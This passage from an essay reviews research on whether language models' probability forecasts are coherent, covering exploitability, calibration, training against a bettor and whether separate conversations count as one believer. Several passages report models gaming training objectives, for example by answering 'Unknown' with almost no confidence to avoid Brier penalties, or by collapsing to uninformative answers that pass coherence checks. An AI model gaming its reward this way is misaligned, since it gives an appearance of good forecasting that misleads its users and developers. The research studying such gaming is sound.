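How incoherent a model appears also depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two systems about items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. Some items concerned whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and others concerned the findings of medical research. The systems were Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. For Qwen, they used both its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and the probabilities it stated in its answer.

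They asked whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct, which gave 480 pairs of questions:

| System and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | Pairs with both answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen tended to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its token probabilities, but more often accepted both when judged by its stated probabilities. How incoherent it is therefore depends on which probabilities are used. The token probabilities may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid beginning an answer with "yes", which has little to do with whether a label applies.

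A separate problem with the stated probabilities is that Qwen used very few distinct values. Of its 960 answers, 70 percent were either 0.95 or 0.05. If a model gives 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation, the pair is coherent, but if it gives 0.95 to both, they sum to 1.90. This explains why 12 percent of Qwen's pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 19 percent of Jev's, yet Qwen's average error was larger.

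Random variation explains only part of Jev's conflicts, since the small differences between its answers to repeated requests would have produced an average gap of only 0.013. Jev also gave too much probability to statements that a particular label was correct, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. People make the same kind of error when they judge several alternatives one at a time. Qwen's token probabilities were too low, adding up to only 0.71.

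Changing the format or language of a question can have a similar effect. Dragonevskiy questioned four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) in several formats. Within a single format, most of their answers were close to coherent. But a bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest by trading the model's Russian yes-or-no answers against its English true-or-false answers to the same questions. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its answers about mountain heights and river lengths, which it was less likely to know, typically conflicted by more than 0.4 when a question was negated or reworded.

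Dragonevskiy also discarded a first run because of a measurement error. The Cyrillic letter labelling one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the recorded probabilities were reversed. The model would have looked badly incoherent on those questions even if its answers had been perfectly coherent.

### Confidence in answers to factual questions

Language models are also asked how confident they are in answers they have already given. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of estimating this confidence, mainly with a Qwen reasoning model of 30 billion parameters:

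- *Verbal confidence* is the probability the model states when asked whether its answer is correct.
- *Logit-based confidence* comes from asking whether the answer is true or false and comparing the probabilities of those two tokens.
- *SliCK* involves sampling sixteen answers to the question and using the share that agree with the given answer.

In one test, Matta and colleagues use two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. A model has to identify the director and then know that person's birthplace. If the question names the director, it should be easier, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer. They call this rule *entailment monotonicity*. When confidence was measured by SliCK, the model violated the rule on 31 percent of the questions. Five smaller or older models violated it on 14 to 40 percent, though each was tested on far fewer questions.

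Verbal confidence had a much lower violation rate, about 5 percent of questions, but the model's stated confidence was close to 1 for nearly everything. Probabilities of 1 for each step and for the whole question satisfy the product rule, since 1 × 1 = 1, and they never fall when the question gets easier. The conflict appeared when Matta and colleagues added up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question. The total should have been 1, but it was off by about 5 on average, because many rival answers had each received a confidence near 1. Dragonevskiy found a related problem in the 7-billion-parameter model, which had low exploitability within each format but was nearly certain on most questions.

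Matta and colleagues point out that a violation shows only that the model lacks coherent beliefs or that the estimate doesn't measure its beliefs faithfully. SliCK also relies on the assumption that how often the model gives an answer matches how likely it thinks that answer is to be correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give reason to doubt this assumption in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They compared the answer a smaller Qwen model was most likely to generate with the one it rated most likely to be correct, and the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

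Matta and colleagues suggest separating the two hypotheses by checking whether an estimate stays the same when the question is reworded. If it does, they attribute any remaining conflict to the model's beliefs. Rewording a question changed the SliCK estimate by 0.16 on average, so by this standard the 31 percent does not show that the beliefs are incoherent. Some of the apparent falls in confidence may also be sampling error, because when a model gives an answer half the time, an estimate from sixteen samples is typically off by about 0.12.

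Another problem is that a perfectly coherent person can break the rule. Suppose you are sure, wrongly, that Smith directed the film, and you know that Smith was born in Paris. You will be very confident that the director was born in Paris, but you may have no idea where Jones, the real director, was born. You would then be less confident about the question with fewer steps, without being incoherent. The rule applies only if you already know who the director was, or if the easier question is about the person you had in mind. Some of the 31 percent may therefore be ordinary mistakes about the first step.

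The excessive totals for rival answers are harder to justify, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer a partial defence. They suggest that when a model has little information about a subject, it treats a claim's appearance in the prompt as evidence for it. A model with no information about an actor called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another context, 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that this may not be strictly irrational, because the two answers rest on different information: in each context, someone has mentioned a particular year.

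Their results fit this explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B up to ten candidate answers to each trivia question, and its total confidence in them tended to be higher on questions it had answered incorrectly, where it was presumably less sure. But the argument defends the model only if people are more likely to mention a claim when it is true. In this experiment the candidates came from the model itself, so their appearance in a prompt was no evidence that they were true, although the model had no information about where they came from.

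### Calibration without coherence

Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by its *calibration*, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Matta and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. This happens, for example, if a model answers 40 percent of a set of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.4. Such a model can also be incoherent. If it gives 0.4 to each of three mutually exclusive answers to the same question, its probabilities add up to 1.2, when they should total at most 1.

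Calibration also depends on which questions we include. A model might be overconfident about history and underconfident about chemistry, yet be well calibrated on the two together. Matta and colleagues give the example of the questions a model gets wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. That example is less informative, because any forecaster who is ever unsure would also be overconfident on the questions they get wrong.

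A coherence test sometimes also reveals a fault in calibration. In Li and colleagues' test, exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so statements naming a single label had to be true a third of the time. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.38, which is too high whichever labels were correct. When one question asked Jev to choose among all three labels, its probabilities always added up to 1, so a calibration test that used only those questions would have missed the excess.

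Calibration can in turn expose faults that a coherence test misses. In Matta and colleagues' study, verbal confidence looked good on entailment because the model rated everything as nearly certain. But the calibration error for verbal confidence was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for SliCK.

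## Are less exploitable models more accurate, and can models be trained to be coherent?

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2035 for accuracy until 2035. They can ask a model about past events instead, but it may have seen the answers in training. Exploitability avoids both problems, since researchers can calculate it as soon as the model has answered. If it also tracked accuracy, they could use it as a substitute for accuracy scores until the outcomes are known.

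### Comparing models

Among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on share returns, the less exploitable ones tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between exploitability and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Exploitability varied about a hundredfold between models, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in Brier score, compared with 101 in exploitability.

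The Brier scores are close together partly because nobody can predict the next day's return very well. Suppose a forecaster ignores the data and always gives 0.25 to each of the four ranges, 0.5 to any two of them and 0.75 to any three. Its Brier score, averaged over the fourteen questions, is 0.214 whatever the return turns out to be, which is close to the worst score among the fifteen models. Its exploitability is zero, lower than that of any of the models. So the correlation found in these fifteen models need not hold for every forecaster. Any newer models that saw the returns in training would have done better on both measures.

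Paleka and colleagues found a more mixed picture. They correlated each model's violations of their ten rules with its Brier score, using one set of questions from forecasting websites and another that they generated from news articles. A positive figure means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. These are some of the results for the arbitrage metric:

| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
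|---|---|---|
| Product rule for conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Weighted average of conditional probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on the probability of "*P* or *Q*" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rules did well on both sets, but testing only negation would have led to opposite conclusions on the two. The choice of metric also matters, since the figure for the weighted-average rule on the website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77 under the frequentist metric. Paleka and colleagues tested only eight models, with a few variations in prompting, so some of the highest and lowest figures are probably due to chance.

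Even a reliable correlation would not show that coherence makes forecasts accurate. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of every kind, so they tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and for comparison they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules together. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to guess which of several models forecasts best, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to improve a model by making it more coherent. To find out whether that works, researchers have to change a model's coherence and measure the effect on its accuracy.

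### Correcting the answers

Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates a related one, such as its negation, and gets a probability for each from an ordinary model. It then replaces both probabilities with the prices that the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose, and returns the new probability for the original question.

The corrected answers can still conflict. For example, the model might give 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The system pairs the first question with the second, and the second with the third, so it answers about 0.55 to the first and 0.65 to the second. Applying the procedure to its own output, up to four times, brought the answers closer together. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, corrections for negation and rewording made forecasts much more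 consistent on those rules, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which says that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The theorem is about the total score for the whole set, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one answer from each set. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5 percent. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the correction improves both answers. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first answer, which was exactly right, less accurate, but it improves the second by enough to lower the total squared error.

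Their data suggest that this happens in practice. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations, whereas a coherent forecaster would have scored the same on both. Projecting a pair onto the nearest coherent probabilities means averaging the answer to the original question with 1 minus the answer to its negation. The averaged forecast's Brier score is lower than the mean of the two original scores, 0.164, by a quarter of the squared gap between the pair's sum and 1. That squared gap averaged 0.047, so the averaged forecasts would score about 0.152. This would be much better than the original forecasts on the negated questions, but no better than those on the original questions.

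The guaranteed improvement is usually small even for the whole set. If exploitability is *e*, we can make the answers coherent without moving any of them by more than *e*, so the guaranteed improvement in the average squared error is at most *e*², or 0.0025 when *e* is 0.05. With *n* questions, the improvement is also at least *e*²/*n*, because at least one answer has to move by *e* or more. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's test, had an average exploitability of 0.199 on fourteen questions, so correcting its answers would lower its Brier score by at least 0.0028. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst scores among the fifteen models. Incoherence therefore directly accounts for some of the differences in accuracy, but the guaranteed improvement from correcting it is negligible for the most coherent models.

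### Training a second model to reconcile forecasts

Projection treats every answer as equally trustworthy. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a smaller language model to look at a group of related questions, along with the GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers and its reasoning for each, and produce new probabilities. The training penalised inaccuracy, incoherence and distance from the original forecasts about equally. They then compared this method with simpler ones and with versions that lacked one ingredient. In the table, negative figures are improvements on the original forecasts:

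| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Order of broader and narrower claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
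| Trained model, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The two methods that achieved perfect coherence did little for accuracy or made it worse. Removing the penalty for incoherence left the trained model much less coherent but no less accurate, since the small difference in Brier score is well within what chance could produce. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but little of the gain in coherence.

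Yuan and colleagues correctly conclude that a system needs all three ingredients to improve both qualities. But their results suggest that the gain in accuracy came mainly from learning to weigh the evidence in the reasoning, not from resolving contradictions. A version that saw ten forecasts of the same question, instead of related questions, was almost as accurate as the full method.

Averaging ten runs made forecasts more accurate and more coherent, although this method does not directly enforce coherence. Random variation makes forecasts less accurate and makes related forecasts conflict, so it is another possible reason why more accurate models tend to be more coherent.

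### Training for accuracy

The actual outcomes are always coherent, so a forecaster's exploitability cannot exceed its largest error on any question. An almost perfectly accurate forecaster must therefore be almost perfectly coherent, but smaller improvements in accuracy need not make a forecaster more coherent.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news reports and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not coherence. The model became much more accurate. Its average arbitrage violation on Paleka and colleagues' set of questions about events up to 2028 also fell, from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15 percent. (The paper's main text gives a reduction of 44 percent, but its detailed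 results and the team's post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, give 15 percent.) The reduction was only 4 percent under the frequentist metric.

Results for individual rules varied widely around the average. Violations fell by 67 percent for the rule that a claim is no more probable than anything it implies, but rose by 46 percent for the negation rule. Training on outcomes can therefore improve coherence as a side effect, but it leaves some conflicts in place and makes others worse.

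Dragonevskiy found a sharper split between accuracy and coherence in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on true and false statements raised the model's accuracy on new facts from 55 to 83 percent. But its exploitability on negations did not fall, and its conflicts over transitive relations such as "older than" rose from 0.004 to 0.020.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then made exploitability part of the training. At each step, the program calculated the best available bets against the model and added the bettor's profit to the quantity that training minimises. The bettor could trade a statement against its negation, or a statement's Russian format against its English format.

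In the first experiment, the median exploitability on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, and these models did no better than chance on simple reasoning questions. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. A bettor can't profit from either kind of model, so the penalty didn't discourage collapse.

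The second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of the ten runs were then stable, and a separate set of runs tested the Brier penalty without the bettor:

| Training | Negation (median exploitability) | Two formats (mean exploitability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

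The Brier penalty alone improved coherence on negations, because it pushed each statement and its negation towards opposite truth values. Only the bettor reduced the conflicts between formats. Accuracy on new facts was 85 percent with the bettor and the Brier penalty, and 83 percent with training on facts alone. The extra coherence did not reduce accuracy, but the difference is small enough to be chance, so it is unclear whether coherence improved it.

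Training also reduced conflicts over transitive relations to below the untrained model's level, although the bettor never traded on those relations. In a repetition with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, the improvement on negations largely carried over to a new way of phrasing them. The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. In a follow-up, either weakening the bettor's penalty or strengthening the Brier penalty prevented the collapse, but each change was tested in only two runs.

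These experiments used template sentences with known logical relations. For ordinary text, a system would first have to find the related claims. As a step towards this, Dragonevskiy replaced the calculated bets with a small neural network that had to choose between genuine opportunities and decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on genuine opportunities, up from about 50 percent, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as before.

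Training can also reduce a different kind of inconsistency. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and found that the answer probabilities drifted at first. Fine-tuning the models to keep these probabilities steady reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

### Scoring well with uninformative answers

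The collapsed runs show how a model can get a good coherence score without knowing anything. Always answering 0.5 passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, but it fails on a richer set of events. On Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen questions, it would give an exploitability of 0.25, which is worse than any of the fifteen models. The forecaster who always gives 0.25 to each range would still have an exploitability of zero, though, because adding questions can only expose contradictions, and a forecaster can ignore the evidence and still be consistent.

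Near-certainty is harder to notice because it looks like knowledge. To detect it, Dragonevskiy calculated how far each answer was from a coin flip, on a scale where 0.5 scores 0, 0.9 scores about 0.53, and certainty scores 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on questions about invented things. The larger model's low exploitability on most patterns was therefore partly a result of overconfidence, and comparing the two models on exploitability alone would make it look better than it was.

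A third model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as a sensible forecaster should be. This comparison is useful because we can make it without knowing any outcomes. A model has no basis for being nearly certain which of two fictional mountains is higher if nothing in the prompt indicates the answer. But for real questions, we can tell whether the confidence is justified only by checking the outcomes.

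Models can game accuracy scores too. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 percent of questions, because a wrong answer given with no confidence receives no penalty. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4 percent.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their metrics might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or having an adversary look for ones the model is likely to fail. Either would make it harder for the model to learn a few rules and ignore the rest, but a coherent, uninformative forecaster would still pass the checks.

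### Coherence as a penalty in training

There is still a case for including coherence in training. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training treats each answer separately, and that many faults are visible only when we compare answers to different inputs. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a forecaster can often earn a reward without reasoning properly, and proposes further rewards for consistent reasoning and for answers to related questions.

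Andrews argues that de Finetti's theorem shows which consistency conditions to impose. Penalizing exploitability itself catches every conflict in a model's answers, whereas penalizing violations of selected rules may miss some. This matters because ArbitrageForecaster did not become more consistent on rules it did not target. The exploitability penalty also does not specify which probability function the model should have, so researchers don't need correct answers and can generate as many questions as they like. They can include several wordings of each question so that conflicts between wordings also count, and a second model could look for questions likely to reveal violations.

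Andrews and Sarkar add that the penalty scores a whole set of answers exactly. Many training methods rely on a second model that has learned to judge answers, and its judgements add noise. They also find it promising that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all fourteen questions together. A model trained to think through related events before answering might give more coherent answers to questions asked one at a time.

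Andrews proposes the penalty as a measurement and as a supplement to other training goals, but warns against using it as the only goal, since a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs support this warning, even though they also included training on facts. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that when the other goals are strong enough, the penalty makes forecasts much more consistent with each other and leaves their accuracy about the same. The added consistency may still be useful, because someone who needs several related forecasts for one decision can't easily use forecasts that contradict each other.

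Andrews notes that it matters which axioms the penalty enforces, particularly when researchers extend the approach from probabilities to decisions. The standard axioms rule out preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference some people consider reasonable for a system facing real uncertainty. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

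## Must answers given in separate conversations fit together?

Andrews and Sarkar put each question to a fresh context because people who use the same model usually do so in separate sessions and never see one another's questions. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.25 in one session and 0.5 in another. A bettor who buys a bet on rain in the first session and sells it in the second makes a sure profit. But if the two answers had come from two people, we would say only that they disagreed. A Dutch book across contexts therefore shows incoherence if separate contexts are more like one believer, but only disagreement if they are more like several.

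### A couple and a bookmaker

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), Christensen raised this problem for people. He imagines shopping with his wife when his credence in rain is 25 percent and hers is 50 percent. A bookmaker offers him a bet that loses $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't, then offers her a bet that wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is fair at the credence of the person offered it, and both accept.

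| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen | −$3 | +$1 |
| His wife | +$2 | −$2 |
| The couple together | −$1 | −$1 |

In effect, he has sold for $1 a bet that pays $4 if it rains, and she has bought the same bet for $2. Each of them can be perfectly coherent. If we treated the couple as a single forecaster, their exploitability would be 0.125, half the gap between their credences.

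Christensen was arguing against the claim that one person's credences must fit together over time. That claim relies on combining bets the person accepts at different times. If a combined loss were enough to prove irrationality, he and his wife would be irrational for disagreeing about the weather, and he thought they clearly were not.

In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern quote Rowbottom's 2013 reply that a couple with a joint bank account, who could easily talk before betting, would be irrational in the ordinary sense if they just kept losing money in this way. Easwaran and Stern take a position between the two. They hold that separate sets of credences ought to cohere when their holders share a goal and can coordinate, and that the demand is stronger the more they share and the better they can coordinate.

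In their version of the shopping trip, the couple are buying food for one dinner. The wife expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the husband expects rain and buys a roast. They have paid for two meals and can eat only one, so they should have talked first. Suppose instead that a billionaire shares a politician's aims but is legally forbidden to discuss strategy with him. The billionaire does nothing irrational if their plans clash.

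The same goes for accuracy. If two collaborators give a claim probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not the claim is true. If both moved to 0.5, the total would be 0.50. That gives them a reason to compromise if they care about their combined accuracy. But rival fossil hunters who care only about their own accuracy can each keep their original probability, hoping it turns out to be closer to the truth.

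Easwaran and Stern apply this even within one person. In an example from David Lewis, a man believes that the main street runs east to west, that the railway runs north to south, and that the two are parallel. He uses the first belief to walk around town and the second to catch trains, so the contradiction never causes him trouble. If coherence can matter so little within one person, running two conversations on the same model is not enough to show that their answers should agree.

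### Goldstein's three hypotheses

People who disagree can at least try to reach agreement, but a language model may be unable to avoid conflicts between contexts. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that answers by predicting the next word is bound to be exploitable when someone asks it about related propositions separately. (He makes a parallel argument about choices between actions.)

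The argument uses the difference between a stated probability and the probability of the token that states it. Suppose that *A* and *B* cannot both be true, and we ask a model how likely each of them is, and how likely "*A* or *B*" is. The model divides its weight among three hypotheses about the right answers, each of which is coherent:

| | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (weight 0.4) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
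| Second hypothesis (weight 0.3) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis (weight 0.3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The three hypotheses give three different numbers for *A*, and "30%" has the most weight. They also give three different numbers for *B*, where "40%" has the most weight. But the second and third hypotheses both give "30%" for "*A* or *B*", so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6, which is more than the weight of "70%". A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore give 30%, 40% and 30%, when the third number should be the sum of the first two.

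To turn this into a Dutch book, Goldstein imagines telling the model that it is in a casino and asking at what price it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. If it answers as before, it will buy the bet on *A* for $30, buy the bet on *B* for $40, and sell the bet on "*A* or *B*" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If *A* or *B* turns out to be true, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither is true, no more money changes hands. It loses $40 in every case, or 0.133 per unit staked.

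A person who was unsure which of the three hypotheses gave the true chances would instead average them, using the weights, and get 21%, 25% and 46%. These answers are coherent because a weighted average of probability functions is itself a probability function.

The same problem can arise in other cases, but only when the likeliest hypothesis has a weight below one half and the other hypotheses all disagree with it on some proposition. Goldstein notes that random sampling makes the problem worse. If the model in the example drew each answer at random according to these weights, the three answers would add up correctly only about 17 percent of the time.

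### Does the argument apply to trained forecasters?

Goldstein assumes that the model is *semantically coherent*, meaning that its token probabilities for different questions all come from one consistent view of the propositions those questions are about. He also assumes that the model is uncertain which number to give, and that it reports the most likely number, or a random one, instead of the average. He considers what would happen if the first two assumptions failed.

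A model could avoid conflicts by giving up semantic coherence. Suppose *A* and *B* can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about each. It will answer "no" to both. If it is semantically coherent, it must give "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "*A* or *B*", so it will answer "yes" and contradict itself. It could instead treat *A* and *B* as primary questions and make its answer to "*A* or *B*" match them by giving "no" a probability of 1. Goldstein objects that this model would predict text badly, because people who accept *A* generally accept "*A* or *B*" too. He leaves open whether anyone could make the method work for a whole language.

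The other way to avoid the problem is for the model to be certain which number to give. Goldstein grants that a model could conceivably average the hypotheses earlier in its computation and then give all its weight to "21%". But he expects initial training to prevent this, because people's writing about likelihoods varies as much as their writing about anything else, and because training discourages extreme predictions. He considers later fine-tuning irrelevant, since a fine-tuned model still draws its answer from a distribution over words.

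This seems too quick, because the argument depends on the distribution being spread out, and fine-tuning can change the distribution even though it leaves that procedure in place. Suppose developers reward a model for a good Brier score, as Chandak and colleagues did. By the model's own weights, *A* has a 0.21 chance of being true. The expected squared error is 0.174 for answering 30% and 0.166 for answering 21%. For "*A* or *B*", it is 0.274 for answering 30% and 0.248 for answering 46%. Such training therefore pushes the model towards the average and away from the most likely hypothesis, even when no hypothesis gives that average as its answer. So Goldstein's argument is better understood as being about systems trained only to predict text than about every system with a language model's architecture.

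The results from share returns also suggest that Goldstein's mechanism is not the main cause of incoherence, at least in one model. If GPT-OSS-120B's conflicts came from drawing at random among coherent hypotheses, averaging repeated answers should have removed most of them, because the average of many draws approaches a coherent set of credences (21%, 25% and 46% in Goldstein's example). But its answers to Andrews and Sarkar's questions rarely varied, and averaging them helped only modestly. The model seems instead to give stable answers that do not fit together, which is a failure of semantic coherence. The conflicts were also small, with an average exploitability about a sixty-fifth of the figure for Goldstein's example, though the two sets of questions are not comparable. Goldstein may be right that no such model will ever be *ideally* rational, but his argument gives no estimate of how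 far short it will fall.

A model that reasons before it answers could write out the three hypotheses, calculate the average, and then be almost certain to state it. But the reasoning is also a random sample, so the model might reach a different number in another context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this effect in two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason several times about the same case, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and collected several separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

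So for these models, much of the uncertainty Goldstein describes had moved from the final number to the text before it. A model can reach a firm conclusion in each of two contexts, and the two conclusions can still conflict, much as Christensen's and his wife's do.

### Conversations as separate agents

The conflict in Goldstein's example arises only if the model answers each question without access to its other answers. If all three questions are asked in one conversation, the model predicts its answer about "*A* or *B*" from text that includes its answers about *A* and *B*. A powerful model that had just said 30% and 40% could be certain that the next number should be 70%. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the *agent of the model*, which would have to hold one set of beliefs in every conversation, from the *agent of the context*, which exists only within a single conversation. His argument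 is a serious problem for the agent of the model but is compatible with an agent of the context.

The opinions of an agent of this kind may depend on the order of the questions. Suppose one user asks about *A*, then *B*, then "*A* or *B*", and gets 30%, 40% and 70%. Another user asks about "*A* or *B*" first and gets 30%, the most likely answer. That rules out the first hypothesis, so the model might then give 10% for *A* and 20% for *B*. Each conversation is coherent on its own, but a bettor could buy the bet on "*A* or *B*" for $30 in the second, sell it for $70 in the first, and keep $40, as before.

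Goldstein compares this to a person whose inclinations to bet are incoherent but who always bets consistently with any earlier bets they remember. One could say that this person acquires coherent beliefs when they place the first bet, or that their beliefs remain incoherent and their earlier bets override those beliefs. The same doubt applies to the nearly coherent answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave when it received all fourteen questions about a share's return together.

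Answers given in separate conversations can still be related. Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and vice versa. The predictions were usually better, sometimes by a wide margin, when the decision and the probability came from the same piece of reasoning. But they generally still had some success when the two came from different pieces of reasoning about the same case. Smolin and Wilder infer that different instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it can still be useful to distinguish between them.

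This evidence fits either way of counting believers. Two doctors who trained together and read the same patient's file would also tend to agree, and we could often predict one's decision from the other's opinion. They would still be two people, and a disagreement between them would not make either incoherent.

### When the style of a question changes the price

Averaging removes the conflict in Goldstein's example, but Dragonevskiy describes one that remains even when every answer is already an average. In the earlier case of two authors who disagree about a claim, a perfect predictor of their writing gives the claim 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other, because those are its probabilities that the first author is writing, given the style. In general, if a text in a given style comes from that style's usual author with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, the two answers are (1 + *ρ*)/2 and (1 − *ρ*)/2.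 A bettor who buys a bet on the claim at the lower price and sells one at the higher price gains *ρ*, whether or not the claim is true. Here *ρ* is 0.6, so the bettor gains 0.60 on the pair of bets, or 0.30 per unit staked.

The model's two answers to the same question differ, but each is part of a coherent set of probabilities within its own context. More data and a larger model would not close this gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. Ordinary text-prediction training does not compare answers across contexts, so it does not penalise the gap.

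Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that a rational predictor of text should use style, since it is evidence about who is writing, but points out that the situation changes when people ask the model questions. Someone who asks a question in Russian, or in a casual tone, has usually just chosen how to ask it, and that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy applies the *law of one price*, the economic rule that two assets with the same payoff must have the same price, only to ways of asking a question that whoever deploys the model has declared equivalent in meaning. A model that breaks the rule has not necessarily reasoned badly about text, but it has learned a different task from the one its users need it for.

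This restriction matters because many differences between contexts do carry evidence. If one conversation includes a news story about a flood and another does not, the model should give different probabilities of a flood, just as two people who had read different newspapers would. A bettor could still profit from the gap, but the profit would not show that either answer was unreasonable.

The theorem is about a perfect predictor of two authors, whereas developers train real models further. Dragonevskiy found gaps between small models' Russian and English answers, which are the kind of conflict the theorem predicts. But he compared the results with the theorem only after seeing them, and he acknowledges that matching a pattern to a theorem afterward does not test it. The models might also just be worse at one language or format than the other.

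A context can also assign the model a character to play. A model playing a cautious doctor need not agree with the same model playing an optimistic salesman. Andrews advises testing coherence within one fixed role, which rules out this innocent explanation for a conflict. Different roles cannot explain the results on share returns, because Andrews and Sarkar told the model in every context that it was a forecaster.

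Roles can also be defined too narrowly. If answering in Russian and answering in English counted as separate roles, no test within a role would detect the gaps that Dragonevskiy found, though a bilingual user could quickly encounter them.

### One product or many believers

The case for requiring a model to give the same probability in separate conversations is easiest to see from the point of view of the company that offers it. Suppose two clerks in different branches of an insurance company assess the same flood risk, and one puts the chance of a flood at 25 percent while the other puts it at 50 percent. Each estimate may be sensible, and neither clerk is irrational for disagreeing with a colleague they have never met. But a customer who can trade with both branches at those odds can profit at the company's expense whether or not the flood happens. A company that offers a language model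 to the public is in a similar position, except that its customers mostly use the answers to make decisions, not to bet against the company.

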